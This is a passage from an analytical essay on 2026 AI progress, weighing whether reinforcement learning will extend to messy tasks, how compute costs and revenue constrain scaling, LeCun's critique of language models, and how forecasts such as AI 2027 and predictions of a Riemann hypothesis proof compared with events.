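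Those who expect skill to spread can point to AI agents' progress since late 2025. Many people had thought that agents would first need a new ability, such as learning continually from experience as people do. Wiblin saw essentially no progress on that ability, yet agents became much more useful. He thinks more data, computing power and reinforcement learning made each step more reliable, until delegating a well-specified task was faster than doing it oneself. If agents struggle with messy work because they are unreliable there too, the same approach could eventually succeed.

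The opposing case is that most evidence of progress comes from tasks that are easy to check. Companies have also put more effort into programming than into any other skill, because it is easy to train, sells well and helps them build better AI. *Understanding AI* suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. The transfer experiments described earlier do not settle this, because they mostly tested models on other questions with definite answers.

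A superhuman AI researcher might not need much skill at messy work, because parts of AI research are easy to check, such as whether a change makes training faster, but AI that can automate all white-collar work would need it. Mowshowitz expects a superhuman AI researcher to lead quickly to that wider automation, because it could invent better ways to train AI. People learn professional judgement from far fewer examples than RLVR uses, so such methods are possible in principle. But even if inventing a new method took a day, testing whether it had produced good judgement would still take time.

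### Whether computing costs will slow progress

Ord expects further reinforcement learning to become very expensive, while Epoch AI emphasises how quickly the price of a given level of performance falls. Falling prices help people who use existing abilities more than they help developers trying to reach a new level, who have to pay before the price comes down.

Recent market data support both sides. Wiblin reports that the price of a given amount of computing power had fallen by about 30% a year for a decade, but the cost of renting an NVIDIA H100, an AI chip from 2022, rose by 50% between December 2025 and July 2026. This was probably because demand was growing faster than supply, even though the available computing power was tripling every year. The number of machines that print advanced chips was growing by only about 20% a year. To triple computing power with 20% more machines, the industry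 has to get 2.5 times as much AI computing from each machine every year, by improving the chips or giving AI a larger share of production. That share can't exceed 100%, so this source of growth will eventually run out.

Money could run out before the remaining thresholds are crossed. AI companies and their suppliers were spending around $600 billion on data centres and other investment in 2026, and Wiblin estimates that they need about the same amount in yearly revenue for a good return. OpenAI and Anthropic together were on course to reach annualised revenue of just over $200 billion by the end of the year, but their revenue was growing so quickly that the gap might close within a few years. Wiblin also thinks that using more computation for each answer contributed less to recent progress than many people believed, which weakens the argument that better performance must keep becoming more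 expensive.

Slower growth in computing power would probably delay the thresholds, but the length of the delay depends on which side of the previous dispute is right. If AI finds more efficient training methods quickly enough, developers will need less new hardware to make the same progress. If most improvements require large experiments to test, even excellent AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for computers.

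### Whether language models are the wrong foundation

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has long argued that predicting text will not lead to human-level intelligence. He thinks a system has to learn how the world works from sources such as video, so that it can predict the results of its actions and plan. One of his best-known arguments is that errors add up as a model writes an answer. If every token had a 0.1% chance of taking the answer off course, and the model could never recover, a 10,000-token answer would be right only about once in 22,000 attempts. Reasoning models often write that much and still reach the right answer, because they can notice an error and return to an earlier step. Their success contradicts the assumption that errors are permanent. It is much weaker evidence against LeCun's claim that a system has to learn how the world works,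 since a model can become excellent at proofs without understanding how objects and people behave.

In June, Marcus agreed with Hassabis's January account of what AI was missing and concluded that AGI would not arrive this decade and was "not even close". By that account, AGI must be able to find important new conjectures as well as prove old ones, so the Riemann proof does not refute him. But Marcus made his forecast before most of the year's major mathematical results, and Hassabis has since moved his own date for AGI to 2028 or 2029. Hassabis still says AI lacks continual learning, dependable memory and consistent reasoning, so he and Marcus now seem to disagree more about how quickly developers can fix these weaknesses than about what they are.

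The dispute may never have a clear winner. Reasoning models already add reinforcement learning, search, tools and outside checkers to a model that started by predicting text. If a future system also learned continually and could simulate the physical world, one side could say that language models had been the right foundation, while the other could say that they had not been enough without these additions.

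### How earlier forecasts turned out

Most forecasters expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis much later than it came. Shortly before the proof, Metaculus forecasters expected a solution around 2035, and as recently as July they had expected one in the 2040s. Mowshowitz points out that many users do not update their forecasts, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was at a dinner the night before the announcement when someone asked whether an AI proof was still several years away. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, says he advised against being sure of that, because AI had already proved that the zeros lie within 3/8 of the critical line.

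Some specialists also underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and thought they would need another decade. Wiblin recalls that two months later Karpathy was describing them as a powerful alien tool that was transforming programming.

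Other forecasts were too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes AI going from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July 2026, more data had raised their estimate to about 75%. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this change would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, not counting other influences such as slower growth in computing power.

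The 65% average combines very different results. According to a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, it mostly reflects benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The speed-up from AI was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, while AI companies' revenue was 80% of the predicted level and later exceeded it. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the same kind of speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. This change may partly reflect a different way of measuring the speed-up, so neither result is a secure basis for a forecast.

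Anthropic's prediction of Nobel-level AI in most disciplines by early 2027 also looks too early, though that date has not quite arrived. Models have produced mathematics that would earn a mathematician the highest honours. But in mid-2026, experts rejected the papers that AI agents wrote on open-ended research questions, and a system at Nobel level in most disciplines should be able to write acceptable ones.

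Forecasters can also overreact to a striking result. In the week after the Riemann proof, a prediction market's estimate of the chance that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but calls the jump an overreaction. The proof showed that AI could help solve one very hard problem, but it gave no specific evidence of how close anyone was to resolving P versus NP.
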